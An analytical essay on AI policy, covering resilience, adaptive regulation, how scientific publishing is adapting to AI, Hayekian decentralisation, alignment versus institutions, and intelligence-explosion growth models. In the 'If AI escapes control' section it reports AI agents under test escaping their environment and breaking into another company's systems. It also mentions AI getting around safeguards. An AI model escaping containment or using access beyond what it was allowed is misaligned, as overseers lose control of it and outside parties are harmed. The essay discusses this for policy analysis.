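Narayanan and Kapoor put resilience at the centre of a wider position on AI policy. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, uses "normal" to describe today's AI, to predict its foreseeable future and to recommend how to treat it. They mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. The word does not imply that AI is unimportant, since they also regard electricity and the internet as normal. They advise governments to make reducing uncertainty a major goal and to rely on resilience against catastrophes. In their view, drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turned out to be normal.

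The Knight First Amendment Institute's May 2026 paper *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* develops the argument. It considers an intervention more "extraordinary" the more it restricts people because of harms that have not yet happened, burdens companies rather than the criminals who misuse their products, and bypasses the normal democratic process. The American government's June 2026 order restricting two of Anthropic's models fits at least part of this description.

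Narayanan and Kapoor accept that extraordinary measures worked to some extent for nuclear weapons, because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is very hard to get. AI has no equivalent, because its basic techniques are public and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. A government that wanted to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading would therefore have to license releases, restrict downloadable models and extend its controls with each new technology. A defence that relied mainly on those controls could fail after a single discovery that made models cheaper to train.

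Resilience relies on several defenses rather than one. After the internet made new kinds of attack possible, companies paid outsiders to report flaws, made browsers and operating systems safer, and distributed fixes faster, without restricting people's access to computers. For biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor propose that suppliers screen orders for synthetic DNA, track dangerous materials, and ask trusted experts to look for gaps. These measures help whether or not an attacker uses AI.

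Their November 2026 restatement with Rishi Bommasani announces a research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL). The restatement also places views of AI on a two-by-two chart, with one axis for whether people take AI's transformative potential seriously and the other for whether they take seriously the bottlenecks between a capability and its social effects.

| | Bottlenecks not taken seriously | Bottlenecks taken seriously |
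|---|---|---|
| **Potential taken seriously** | Superintelligence will sweep obstacles aside | Institutions must change to make good use of AI |
| **Potential not taken seriously** | Neither matters much | Existing institutions should stay as they are |

Kapoor and colleagues put many AI chief executives in the top left corner, along with some of the industry's fiercest critics, who also expect capabilities to determine everything and so focus on slowing them down. They place people who want technology to fit existing professions and rules in the bottom right. The organisation belongs in the top right, where Kapoor and colleagues see few others.

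Kapoor and colleagues illustrate the difference with medicine. Someone in the top left might predict that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases. Someone in the bottom right might reply that AI can speed up drug discovery but not clinical trials, which take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree about the trials but ask how to make testing faster, for example by replacing some of it with computer simulation or redesigning the regulator's procedures. This is a useful correction to both sides, but reform is difficult because some of the delay in a clinical trial protects patients, and no simulation yet reveals every side effect.

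The restatement proposes more reform than the original essay did. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor stressed that controlling AI did not require drastic policy, whereas the new organisation expects adaptation to require "dramatic institutional change". These positions are compatible, since someone can oppose emergency powers over AI companies and still want to rebuild the drug regulator. But dramatic reform is much harder to carry out than the word "normal" suggests.

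Kapoor and colleagues also call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. This is plausible but hard to verify. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation, but nobody keeps similar accounts for AI. Much of the relevant spending, such as on hospital generators and banks' fraud departments, is not labelled as AI-related. Interest is growing, however. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that resilience and risk management should be core parts of American strategy for competing in AI.

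### Reforms that help governments learn

Bernardi and colleagues recommend that governments set up systems for reporting AI incidents and protect whistleblowers. Aviation offers a model for incident reporting. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report near misses in confidence to NASA, which does not regulate them. Their regulator usually waives penalties for honest mistakes that they report promptly. AI companies would probably also report more if doing so did not expose them to lawsuits, though confidentiality would keep the public from learning which products were dangerous. The bigger problem is that AI incidents can be harder to recognise than near misses between aircraft. A rejected job applicant, for example, may never learn that an AI system made the decision.

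Governments also need faster statistics. Since 2023, the US Census Bureau has asked a large sample of businesses about AI every two weeks, much more often than in its older technology surveys. AI companies could add aggregate data on the tasks people use AI for, as Bernardi and colleagues suggest. Frequent surveys are noisier than annual ones, so officials would have to avoid reacting to every small change. The automatic unemployment benefits that Anthropic proposes would also depend on timely figures.

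Information only helps if governments can change their rules in response. "Adaptive regulation" means writing rules on the assumption that they will need revision, which is one way to follow the philosopher David Collingridge's advice to keep technology correctable. Canada's Bank Act, for example, expires unless Parliament renews it, normally every five years. An expiry date forces legislators to make a decision, but it risks removing a useful protection during a political deadlock. A rule with only a review date stays in force if nobody acts. Neither type of date guarantees a serious review. The US Congress gave 16 surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act an expiry date, then made 14 permanent in 2006.

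Reviewing such rules takes people who understand the technology. Congress closed its advisory body, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1995 to save about $20 million a year. FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* suggests that many people are interested in this kind of work, and it also calls for governments to improve their ability to oversee AI and respond to incidents. Experts also need access to the AI models. Bernardi and colleagues note that Britain's AI Safety Institute, which the government set up to test advanced models, at first failed to get access to leading models before their release.

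Kapoor and Narayanan explain why governments have neglected such reforms. Resilience needs legislators to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and thousands of schools, hospitals and firms to act on warnings. This is very difficult in the United States because the government has accumulated so many procedures and opportunities to block a decision. A president acting alone, however, can restrict a few AI companies, and voters may like seeing those companies bear the cost. This explanation also weakens their proposal. If a government is bad at ordinary policymaking, a strategy that depends on ordinary policymaking may fail just when people need it.

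### Scientific publishing in 2026

Scientific publishing has already adapted to AI several times. Researchers use the website arXiv to share papers, mainly in physics, mathematics and computing, before formal review. Volunteer moderators check that each paper is suitable. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that monthly submissions roughly doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 papers also generated almost 9,000 requests for support.

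The site had been tightening its rules for about a year. It first stopped accepting most review articles and opinion papers in computer science, as Gault (2026) recounts for 404 Media. In January 2026 it began requiring an established author to vouch for each new author. In May it announced one-year bans for people who submitted unchecked AI output, such as invented references. Research integrity experts welcomed the bans but doubted that anyone could enforce them at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026). In October the site limited each person to two submissions a month, with no more than three under consideration at once. In Bernardi and colleagues' terms, most of these rules are avoidance, the moderators provide defence, and the site's ability to withdraw a bad paper is a remedy.

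Submissions to the site still rose, reaching a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). This was 4.4% more than in September, compared with average growth of just under 3% a month over the previous two years. The cap may still have had some effect, since October is often busier than September and the total might have been higher without it, but one month is too little evidence to tell.

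The cap was also poorly suited to reducing total submissions. About 21,000 people submitting two papers each would be enough to reach October's figure. Because the cap applies to the person who submits a paper, large teams can divide submissions among their members, as telescoper (2026) points out on an astronomy blog. The cap is better suited to its other purpose, stopping a few prolific authors from taking up most of the moderators' time.

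Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap ties the pace of science to the hours volunteers can spare. A researcher who uses AI to get from one result to the next in days now has to wait, and rejected papers count towards the limit. This is a fair criticism of a permanent cap, but Boboris calls the rule a stopgap while the site improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

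AI has made it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding them. The organisers of the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference, therefore feared talks by authors who could not answer basic questions about their own papers. STOC limited each author to five submissions for 2027, made the papers public and ended anonymous submission. Authors and reviewers may all use AI if they disclose it. Authors must also submit a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which one of them explains the work. STOC treats a paper without a video as withdrawn, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

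These rules have drawbacks. A brilliant mathematician may be a nervous speaker or have poor English. In a 2017 experiment at another computer science conference, reviewers who could see authors' names were more likely to favour famous authors and leading universities. One institution's adaptation can also interfere with another's. The STOC call for papers originally required authors to post every submission on arXiv, where someone with five papers would have hit the monthly cap unless co-authors helped. In the end the organisers posted the papers themselves.

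The organisers had expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, compared with about 800 in each of the previous two years. The public list on the STOC website shows 1,665, or about 17 for each of the 99 committee members, though some authors may since have missed the video deadline. The organisers call the rules experiments and promise to learn which work. That will be difficult because they introduced them all at once, with no comparison group.

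Other conferences are revising their rules too. FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, banned AI-written text in 2026 but will allow it in 2027 if authors disclose it (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, *Preparing for FAccT 2027*, 2026). The organisers of FOCS, another leading theory conference, are surveying researchers about possible changes until January 2027 (Rabani, Canetti and Servedio, *FOCS community survey*).

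Academic publishing is one of the easiest institutions to adapt to AI. Conference organisers know a lot about AI and can change the rules by committee vote within months, and a bad paper usually does little harm before someone corrects it. Even so, the number of papers has grown faster than the organisers' ability to handle them.

### Measuring a general capacity

It is hard to know whether resilience has improved until a crisis tests it. In 2019, the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second in the world for epidemic preparedness, but both then had high death rates from Covid-19. A later analysis, which adjusted for countries' age structures and uncounted deaths, found that higher-scoring countries did tend to have fewer deaths. Still, the index measured laboratories and plans better than it measured whether leaders would use them or citizens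 would cooperate.

Measures of how ready a country is for AI could repeat this mistake by counting data centres and engineers. Chatham House, a British policy institute, suggests adding the openness of institutions, press freedom, the rule of law and economic equality. These probably matter a good deal, but they change slowly and have many causes, so a minister could not use them to judge last year's spending. Exercises would produce results sooner. For example, a health service could switch off its AI systems for a day and see whether staff could still treat patients.

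Resilience also needs spare capacity, which looks like waste when nothing goes wrong, and AI gives organisations new ways to cut it. The British campaign group Connected by Data argues in *AI and Resilience* (2024) that digital services are removing everyday human contact that helps people cope, such as a post office worker's chat with an elderly customer. A government could therefore spend more on emergency planning while its other departments made people less able to cope in an emergency.

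### Attackers and irreversible harms

Slow adoption protects society from some effects of AI, but not from crime. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that attackers can use a new tool without reorganising a company or waiting for a regulator. They recall that in the early years of the web, 15-year-olds could shut down leading shopping sites. Defenders recovered partly because they could use the same automated tools as attackers and had better access to their own systems. AI may give defenders the same advantage, but a large software company can use it far more easily than a village school.

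A fix also has to reach the people who need it. In March 2017, Microsoft released one for a serious Windows flaw. Two months later, the WannaCry attack exploited that flaw and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts, many of which had not installed the fix. If AI shortens the time between discovering a flaw and exploiting it from months to hours, systems will have to update themselves, because warning people will not be enough.

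A good defence can also fail if there are enough attacks. If each attack independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% for ten attacks and 87% for 200. Gabe and Shimi (2026) argue in *The Destabilising Effect of Technology* that this kind of problem is general, because people find destructive uses of a new technology sooner than constructive ones, and that society can no longer consistently absorb the shocks. The fall in road deaths suggests that society can still regain control over time, but it does not show that society can do so for several technologies at once.

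A second successful attack on a hospital's records would be bad but survivable. A pandemic that killed most of humanity could leave nobody able to improve the defences. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that even a brief failure to stop some harms may make them permanent. One remedy they suggest for losing control to AI decision-makers is for government agencies to remove harmful AI systems from important roles, but this works only while the agencies still have the power to do so.

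When a harm cannot be remedied, there is reason to put more weight on preventing it, and to value restrictions on the most capable models more highly than Kapoor and Narayanan do. This is compatible with building resilience, which can include preventive measures such as screening DNA orders. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that holding back a model for a few months can give defenders time to prepare. If defenders would get no second chance, those months could be very valuable, provided that hospitals, laboratories and software companies use them to fix their weaknesses.

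## Relying on decentralised adaptation or working on the technology first

Most of the proposals so far rely on a public body to act, for example by paying benefits or inspecting AI systems. Some sceptics would leave most adaptation to firms, courts, families and local governments, which can each try something and drop it if it fails. Others would work on the technology first, by aligning AI with what people want or by slowing its development.

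### Knowledge that planners lack

The case for decentralised adaptation owes much to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who asked in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) how a society can use knowledge that no single person has. Well-chosen experts may be able to bring together most scientific knowledge, but people also need to know about particular times and places. A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows about an opportunity that will soon be gone. Statistics can't give a central planner this knowledge, because they lump together things whose differences may matter.

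Prices help people adjust to changes without knowing what caused them. If a tin mine closes, or someone finds a new use for tin, the price rises and thousands of manufacturers use less tin. Some switch to other materials, which then also become more expensive, so the users of those materials adjust too.

Hayek thought that economic problems arise only when something changes, and that society's main economic problem is adapting quickly. Transformative AI would be an extreme case of such change. The manager of a small surveying firm might find within a week that AI writes good reports but overlooks damp, and could divide the work differently the next morning. A ministry with national figures on surveyors might not notice the problem for years.

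AI might weaken this argument by reading every email and maintenance log in a company and passing on what it learned. But Hayek observed that people's local knowledge is useful only if they make the decisions themselves or actively cooperate with whoever does. Employees who expect the software to take their jobs have little reason to share how they do them.

### Failed state schemes

In his 1998 book *Seeing Like a State*, the political scientist James Scott described what can happen when governments ignore local knowledge. In the late eighteenth century, foresters in Prussia and Saxony began replacing mixed woodland with rows of trees of a single species, often Norway spruce, which were easy to count and sell. The first generation grew very well, but the second did much worse, and some forests produced 20% to 30% less wood, because the foresters had cleared away the undergrowth and dead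 wood that kept the soil fertile. In the 1970s, Tanzania's government moved about five million people into planned villages, often onto land the farmers knew less well than the land they had left.

Scott thought the worst disasters happened when a government with great faith in scientific planning could impose its plan on a public too weak to resist. A democracy that extends unemployment benefits is very different from such a government, so Scott's cases are a better argument against remaking every school to a single design than against extending benefits.

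They also provide less support for leaving everything to companies than some admirers suppose. Scott warned that large firms can impose uniformity just as states can. If a billion people took advice from a handful of AI models, much local knowledge could disappear without any government plan. Mistakes can also go unnoticed for a long time, as in the German forests, where the damage took about a century to become clear.

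### Permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, has spent decades arguing for "permissionless innovation", which means letting people create new things without prior approval. In R Street Institute's *Bottling Up Innovation, Adam Thierer’s Fight for Technological Freedom*, he contrasts this with the precautionary principle, under which innovators need approval first. According to R Street's *The high price of regulating AI*, he would let experiments proceed unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and would use narrow laws against particular abuses. Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* explains that this would limit the government to enforcing existing laws and helping industry set voluntary standards.

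The history of encryption supports Thierer. As Kapoor and Narayanan recount for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the American government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed giving itself access to all private messages, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released an encryption program. Courts and later administrations removed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online shopping and banking. Officials had foreseen that criminals would use encryption but had given too little weight to its use by everyone else.

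Other cases support caution. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better evidence that it was safe. The drug caused birth defects in 17 American children, compared with more than 10,000 worldwide. When Kelsey first refused, nobody had shown that the drug harmed unborn children, so it might have passed Thierer's test.

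Several recent authors apply similar ideas to advanced AI. In *The AI Future*, Frazier (2026) rejects predictions of both doom and endless prosperity, and recommends governing AI step by step while respecting people's rights. In *AI and the Economy*, Zeytoon-Nejad (2026) describes AI as the latest wave of "creative destruction", the process by which new firms and products continually replace old ones. But Zeytoon-Nejad expects the results to depend on laws and institutions, so this view only partly supports leaving adaptation to markets.

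An essay from AEI, a free-market research institute in Washington, argues that adapting quickly matters more than predicting perfectly. Its example is Covid-19, where private companies in competitive markets developed the mRNA vaccines. But US government scientists helped design Moderna's vaccine, and the government ordered hundreds of millions of doses from several companies before the trials had finished. The example is therefore better evidence for competition with generous public funding than for competition alone.

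### What markets and courts leave out

Citizens have some political influence because their government needs their work, but nobody buys or sells this influence, so it has no price. A firm deciding whether to replace ten clerks with AI compares their wages with the cost of the software. It has no reason to consider that the state will depend slightly less on its citizens, and the effect of ten clerks is too small to notice anyway. If every firm made the same choice, the total effect could be very large. Carbon dioxide emissions pose a similar problem, which governments can address by taxing each tonne, but nobody has a unit for measuring political influence.

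Decentralised learning also takes time. Suppose a state needs two years to find out whether a new rule works, and other states need three more to copy it. In Korinek and Suh's scenario where machines can do every task within five years, wages collapse after about three, before the other states have finished copying the rule. Courts can be even slower, as the long delay over compensation for factory accidents showed.

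Trial and error works best when people can recover from their mistakes. A restaurant that tries a bad idea loses some money, and other restaurants learn from it. But a country that lets one person take control of an automated army may never get a second attempt. Thierer's exception for concrete, near-term threats would not cover a gradual loss of influence, because no single step would look dangerous enough. The AEI essay does recommend that governments invest in early warning, which helps only if someone can act on the warning.

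Some government action is compatible with Hayek's argument. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), he accepted that the state could guarantee everyone a minimum of food, shelter and clothing and help to organise social insurance. A cash payment to people who lost their jobs would fit this view, because the government would only have to decide the amount, and each family could choose whether to spend it on a course, a move or childcare. If officials instead gave grants to retrain for occupations they had picked, they would need the kind of knowledge that Hayek thought they lacked.

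### If AI escapes control

People who want to work on the technology first worry that AI could make other preparations pointless. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In Stanford HAI's *Can AI Be Slowed Down?* (2026), the computer scientist Diyi Yang points out that hundreds of agents worked together over an extended period. Surya Ganguli, an applied physicist, says the science of such groups has barely begun. If much more capable agents took over power grids and armies, a well-organised civil service would make little difference.

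A simple formula shows how far this argument goes. Let c be the probability that people keep control of AI, and let q be how good the future is if they do, as a share of the best they could achieve. If a future without human control is worth nothing, then

expected value = c × q.

Suppose c is 80% and q is 50%. Raising c by one percentage point adds 0.5 points to the expected value, while raising q by one point adds 0.8, so the danger of losing control reduces the value of improving institutions by only a fifth. If c were 20%, raising q by one point would add 0.2, and work on control would look much better. In the formula, c and q are independent, but good institutions could also raise c, for example by inspecting AI companies properly.

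Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* similarly compares making survival likelier with making the future better if humanity survives. It notes that there would be more to gain from working on survival if surviving almost guaranteed a near-best future. The case for working on how good the future is rests on the belief that humanity is already closer to the maximum on survival than on how well things go afterwards.

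Davidmanheim (2025) argues in *but is increasing the value of futures tractable?* that improving the quality of the long-term future is much less feasible than reducing the risk of a catastrophe that ends or permanently ruins it. Long-term developments are complicated, there is little evidence about what affects them, and it is hard to find measures that would help across many possible futures. Raising q by one point might therefore take far more resources than raising c by one point.

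### Comparing broad and targeted work

Beckstead's writings and the debate around them suggest comparing broad and targeted work by how many causal steps each requires, how neglected each is, and how useful each remains if expectations about the future turn out to be wrong.

Alignment research can reach its goal in two steps, if researchers find a way to make AI report honestly and a company uses it. Education has a longer path, because better schools would have to produce wiser voters, who choose better legislators, who pass better AI laws, which companies then obey. If each step has an 80% chance of success, a two-step plan works 64% of the time and a five-step plan only 33%. But education could also help by many other routes. With ten independent routes that each have a 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 40%. The routes are not independent, though, because all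 ten would fail if transformative AI arrived before today's pupils grew up.

Targeted work can also be more neglected. Beckstead argued in his dissertation that markets, governments and charities have little incentive to deal with threats to humanity's survival. Ord estimates that broad work gets tens of thousands of times more money, which suggests that an extra dollar does more good in targeted work. If each doubling of the budget did equal good in both areas, and broad work got 10,000 times as much money, an extra dollar for targeted work would do as much good as an extra $10,000 for broad work.

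That figure is misleading for AI policy, though, because it compares a small field with nearly everything governments spend on schools and ministries. Few people design election audits for AI-run voting systems, for example. *How to Make the Future Better* makes a similar point about autocracy. Many people work to prevent it in general, but they often neglect the particular ways AI could bring it about. The amount already being spent is therefore a good reason not to give more money to education in general, but a weak reason not to prepare institutions for AI.

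Broad work does better when people are wrong about what is coming, as in Beckstead's telephone example. The writer Gwern Branwen, quoted on the EA Forum, imagines someone in England in 1500 trying to prevent the destruction of humanity. This person would probably have spent a lifetime studying the Devil and the Apocalypse. Something similar but milder has already happened to alignment researchers. Much of their early work assumed AI with an explicitly programmed goal, and language models turned out to be quite different.

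It is also hard to know whom to help. In *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future*, an interview with Muehlhauser, Beckstead said that how well humanity copes with a challenge depends on how well people can cooperate, how intelligent they are, and whether they have good tools, information and motives. Sometimes the performance of a few key people matters most, such as those who ran the atomic bomb project, but nobody knows beforehand who they will be. Harry Truman, who approved the bomb's use, learned the details of the project only after becoming president in April 1945.

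Targeted work can also help even if we know very little about the distant future, which is why Beckstead found preventing existential catastrophes attractive. People who deflect an asteroid must be right that it is coming, but they do not need to know what their descendants will value. However, it is much easier to establish that an asteroid is coming than to establish most claims about AI.

Beckstead later became less sceptical of targeted work, but in a podcast interview (Wiblin 2017, *Nick Beckstead on how to spend billions of dollars preventing human extinction*) he still called it plausible that the most important task is to give powerful countries well-functioning institutions. The choice between the two depends on how large the catastrophic risks are, how far people can reduce them, and how likely a good future is if no catastrophe happens. Philosophers have not settled the wider question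 of whether there are many ways to improve the far future or whether the standard arguments support only a more limited view. Greaves and Tarsney consider it in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* and reach no firm conclusion.

### Obedient AI in a badly run country

Solving alignment would still leave a serious risk that people misuse AI to gain power. Beckstead told Wiblin that even if people keep control of AI, a group with an advantage in the technology could concentrate power and use it badly. For example, an army of robots that reliably obeys a president is very dangerous if the president wants to cancel an election. Leaving such problems to later, wiser AI systems, as some people would, could fail because those systems might take their instructions from whoever had already gained power.

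The two dangers can also make each other worse. A government that fears what a rival would do with advanced AI has a reason to build its own before anyone has solved alignment. Beckstead wanted more people to look for an approach that would address both dangers and that the main companies and states could accept. This is institutional work, but with a quite specific purpose.

Good alignment research also needs institutions that will use it. Suppose researchers find a method that makes AI much safer but 20% more expensive to run. Companies might use it only if a regulator or an agreement bound all of them and someone could check that they complied.

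### Slowing AI to buy time

Slowing AI could help both alignment researchers and institutions. Forethought's *Better Futures* lists slowing the intelligence explosion as one way to keep humanity's options open. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slower change can give people valuable time to shape a technology's effects, but they criticise people who treat the status quo as a goal in itself, such as those who resist self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. Delay can also lead to deaths from disease if AI would have found treatments sooner.

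How useful a delay is depends on its length. Kapoor and Narayanan think trying to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading would gain a few months at most. In that time, a software company could fix some flaws, but a state could not replace its unemployment insurance system or educate a generation.

A delay of several years would probably require an agreement between countries. Stanford HAI reports that competition between AI companies, and between the United States and China, makes a simple pause increasingly hard to imagine. Inspectors would have to check large data centres, and each government would have to trust the inspections enough to hold back. So a long slowdown would itself depend on building strong institutions first.

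Decentralised adaptation would also benefit from a long slowdown. If one round of local experiments takes five years, a ten-year delay allows two more rounds. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages still collapse when automation takes 20 years instead of five, so delay alone would not solve that problem. A delay would, however, give capital accounts time to grow and voters time to decide what should replace wages.

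### Evidence that could settle the matter

The case for decentralised adaptation would be stronger if good local solutions spread quickly without central direction. For example, one hospital might develop a safe way of using AI to check prescriptions, and most other hospitals might copy it within a year. The case would also be stronger if customers could switch easily between many AI suppliers, because one supplier's mistake would then affect fewer people. If a few companies gained lasting control of the market, that would be evidence against relying on decentralised adaptation.

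Putting alignment first would make more sense if more capable AI systems kept getting around their safeguards and extra funding clearly helped researchers prevent this. A slowdown would look more promising if rival countries made a limited agreement and inspectors could show that both sides were keeping it. Work on institutions would deserve more of the effort if AI remained obedient for years while its owners gained control over courts and elections.

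History could provide evidence sooner. Beckstead suggested to Muehlhauser that researchers study how well people coped with unprecedented challenges in the past and which efforts helped. Such cases could show whether general strengths, such as honest officials and good science, usually mattered more than preparation for the specific threat. Researchers would need to include failures as well as famous successes, since preparation that prevented a disaster may have left little for historians to notice.

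## How fast AI capabilities turn into social change

Two people with the same goals may favor different first steps if one expects AI to transform society over thirty years and the other expects it within three. Over thirty years, a state can replace its benefits computers, try several kinds of wage insurance and wait for better schools to produce better-informed voters. If it has only three, it has to rely on its existing institutions and on plans that officials wrote beforehand. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that some AI company leaders expect machines to do most economically valuable work at a human level within one to four years. If that happened, much of the preparation that governments are only starting to discuss could come too late.

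AI can also improve quickly without quickly changing most people's lives. In a survey of AI researchers cited by Sarma and colleagues, the median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Answers shift by 10 to 15 years with the wording of the question, so the 69-year gap is a poor forecast, but it suggests that many researchers expect the use of AI to lag far behind its abilities.

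### A century of progress in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade by making research effort grow much faster. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year worldwide. They estimate that research effort by AI grows at least 25-fold a year, because running a model of a given ability takes about a tenth as much computing as it did the year before, and the computing available for running models grows about 2.5-fold a year.

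Growth that fast is easy to miss at first. If AI did 1% as much research as people, it would do 25% as much a year later and more than six times as much the year after that. This calculation assumes that AI can do nearly all the thinking that researchers do, because running more copies of an AI that can't choose good research questions wouldn't give it that skill. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably reach that point within two decades, and perhaps much sooner.

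More research does not speed up progress in proportion, because some researchers duplicate each other's work and later discoveries are harder than earlier ones. The paper uses a standard formula from growth economics that includes both effects:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. The paper sets λ at 0.75, so 100 times as much research effort makes progress about 30 times faster. It sets β at 2.4, so each time the technology level doubles, the same effort produces about a fifth as much growth.

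In this formula, making progress ten times faster takes about 21.5 times as much research effort. Because discoveries get harder, keeping up that pace for a decade requires effort to grow a further 40% a year, which multiplies it by another 29, for a total increase of roughly 600-fold. In the paper's conservative scenario, companies can no longer increase the computing they use to train models by the time AI matches human researchers, and AI's research effort then grows only fivefold a year. Over a decade, that still multiplies the effort by about ten million, enough for more than 300 years' worth of progress at the usual rate.

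AI could also speed up its own improvement, if AI systems found ways to make the next generation more efficient and that generation did the same. This is how an intelligence explosion would start. Most inventions that help their own makers don't set off such a process. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Xerox photocopier of 1959, which must have saved Xerox's engineers some time but did not lead to explosive progress in photocopiers. For AI progress to keep accelerating, each doubling of research effort has to at least double the performance of the software. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance of this at roughly even, though their conservative scenario does not depend on it.

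"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" illustrates what a century of progress in one decade would demand of governments by replaying the century after 1925 at ten times the speed. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. For the people involved, it would be like living through the real century while awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

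### Experiments and other slow steps

The opposing argument is that research, and the use of its results, includes slow steps that extra thinking cannot speed up much. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, apply a rule from computer engineering called Amdahl's law. If AI makes a fraction f of a project s times faster and leaves the rest alone, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

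If AI makes half of the work on a project 100 times faster, the whole project goes just under twice as fast. If AI makes 90% of the work 100 times faster, the project goes about nine times as fast. A century of progress in a decade requires a tenfold speed-up, which is possible only if AI can speed up more than 90% of the work.

Kapoor and Narayanan add that some bottlenecks become noticeable only after others are removed. For example, few people worried about how to power data centres before companies started spending hundreds of billions of dollars on them.

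MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that experiments will slow technological progress, but argue that it could still be rapid overall. They treat progress as an average across fields, so fast advances in mathematics and software could make up for a standstill in particle physics. Researchers could also use AI to do the equivalent of millions of years of thinking, both to plan the most useful experiments and to study the results. Simulations could replace some experiments, and robots could eventually run others. To allow for the remaining delays, MacAskill and Moorhouse raise their estimate of the necessary increase in research effort to 10,000-fold. The increase in their conservative scenario is still a thousand times larger than that.

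That margin depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. The paper's adjustment treats them as partial substitutes, with thinking contributing 70% and physical work and equipment 30%. Under that assumption, ten million times as much thinking in the same laboratories produces about 80,000 times as much research. But if an experiment must run for two years, more thinking adds very little once people have planned it well.

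In the paper's footnotes, MacAskill and Moorhouse also try a less favourable formula, in which extra researchers gradually run out of useful things to do in parallel. Ten million times as much research effort then speeds up progress only about 13 times, even without allowing for discoveries getting harder. They concede that their case is no longer clear under this formula, so their conclusion is much less secure than a margin of a thousand suggests.

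The two sides largely agree that institutions change slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, see this as a reason to expect AI's effects to arrive over decades. MacAskill and Moorhouse see it as a danger, because new weapons or surveillance tools could appear before governments know how to control them. Both could be right, since a drug regulator, for example, can delay a medicine but has no power over a foreign army's drones.

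### Forty years to electrify the factory

The economic historian Paul David made the best-known historical case for delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), where he tried to explain why computers had done so little for productivity by looking at the history of electric power. Central power stations opened in London and New York in 1882. In 1900, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took roughly two more decades to supply half.

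In a steam-powered factory, an engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts ran from the shafts to each machine. When they switched to electricity, many owners at first just replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts, which saved little. The big gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, stop one without stopping the rest, and put up lighter, single-storey buildings. But it rarely paid to tear down a factory that was still in good condition, and electricity had to get cheaper first. David attributed about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s to the spread of these individual motors.

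An insurance company that gives every clerk an AI assistant but still sends each claim through six approvals is like an early electrified factory that replaced its steam engine with one big motor and kept the old layout. If AI took as long to spread as electricity did, counting from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, then by about 2060 it would be doing half of the work it could do.

AI differs from electricity in ways that should speed its adoption, though. People can use it on computers and phones they already own, so offices don't need rewiring. Unlike the electric motor, which couldn't help redesign factories, AI can also help with its own introduction by writing software and drafting new procedures. David warned against pushing the comparison with electricity too far even for computers, because information, unlike electric current, costs almost nothing to pass on.

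Other differences tend to slow adoption. An AI system can give a wrong answer that looks right, whereas a stopped motor is obvious, so a firm has to learn which AI results to check. The law also reserves some decisions for certain professionals, such as doctors and judges.

### Adoption, productivity and jobs in 2026

AI has already spread faster than electric motors did, but much of the use is light. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) cites Census Bureau survey figures showing that a quarter of American businesses use AI, as do over 60% of those in computing and publishing. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), 53% of employees surveyed in the third quarter of 2026 said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. The two surveys can both be right, because a count of businesses gives a corner shop the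 same weight as a bank with 100,000 staff, and employees can use AI even if their firm hasn't adopted it.

Firms have found it harder to profit from AI than to start using it. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported that AI had affected their operating profit, no more than before. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour in American businesses outside farming grew 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, which is at the low end of the range for the previous two years.

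These figures look like those from the early decades of electrification, and they are evidence against the expectation that today's AI would transform the economy at once. They are much weaker evidence about MacAskill and Moorhouse's prediction, because the decade of rapid change they predict begins only when AI can match human researchers.

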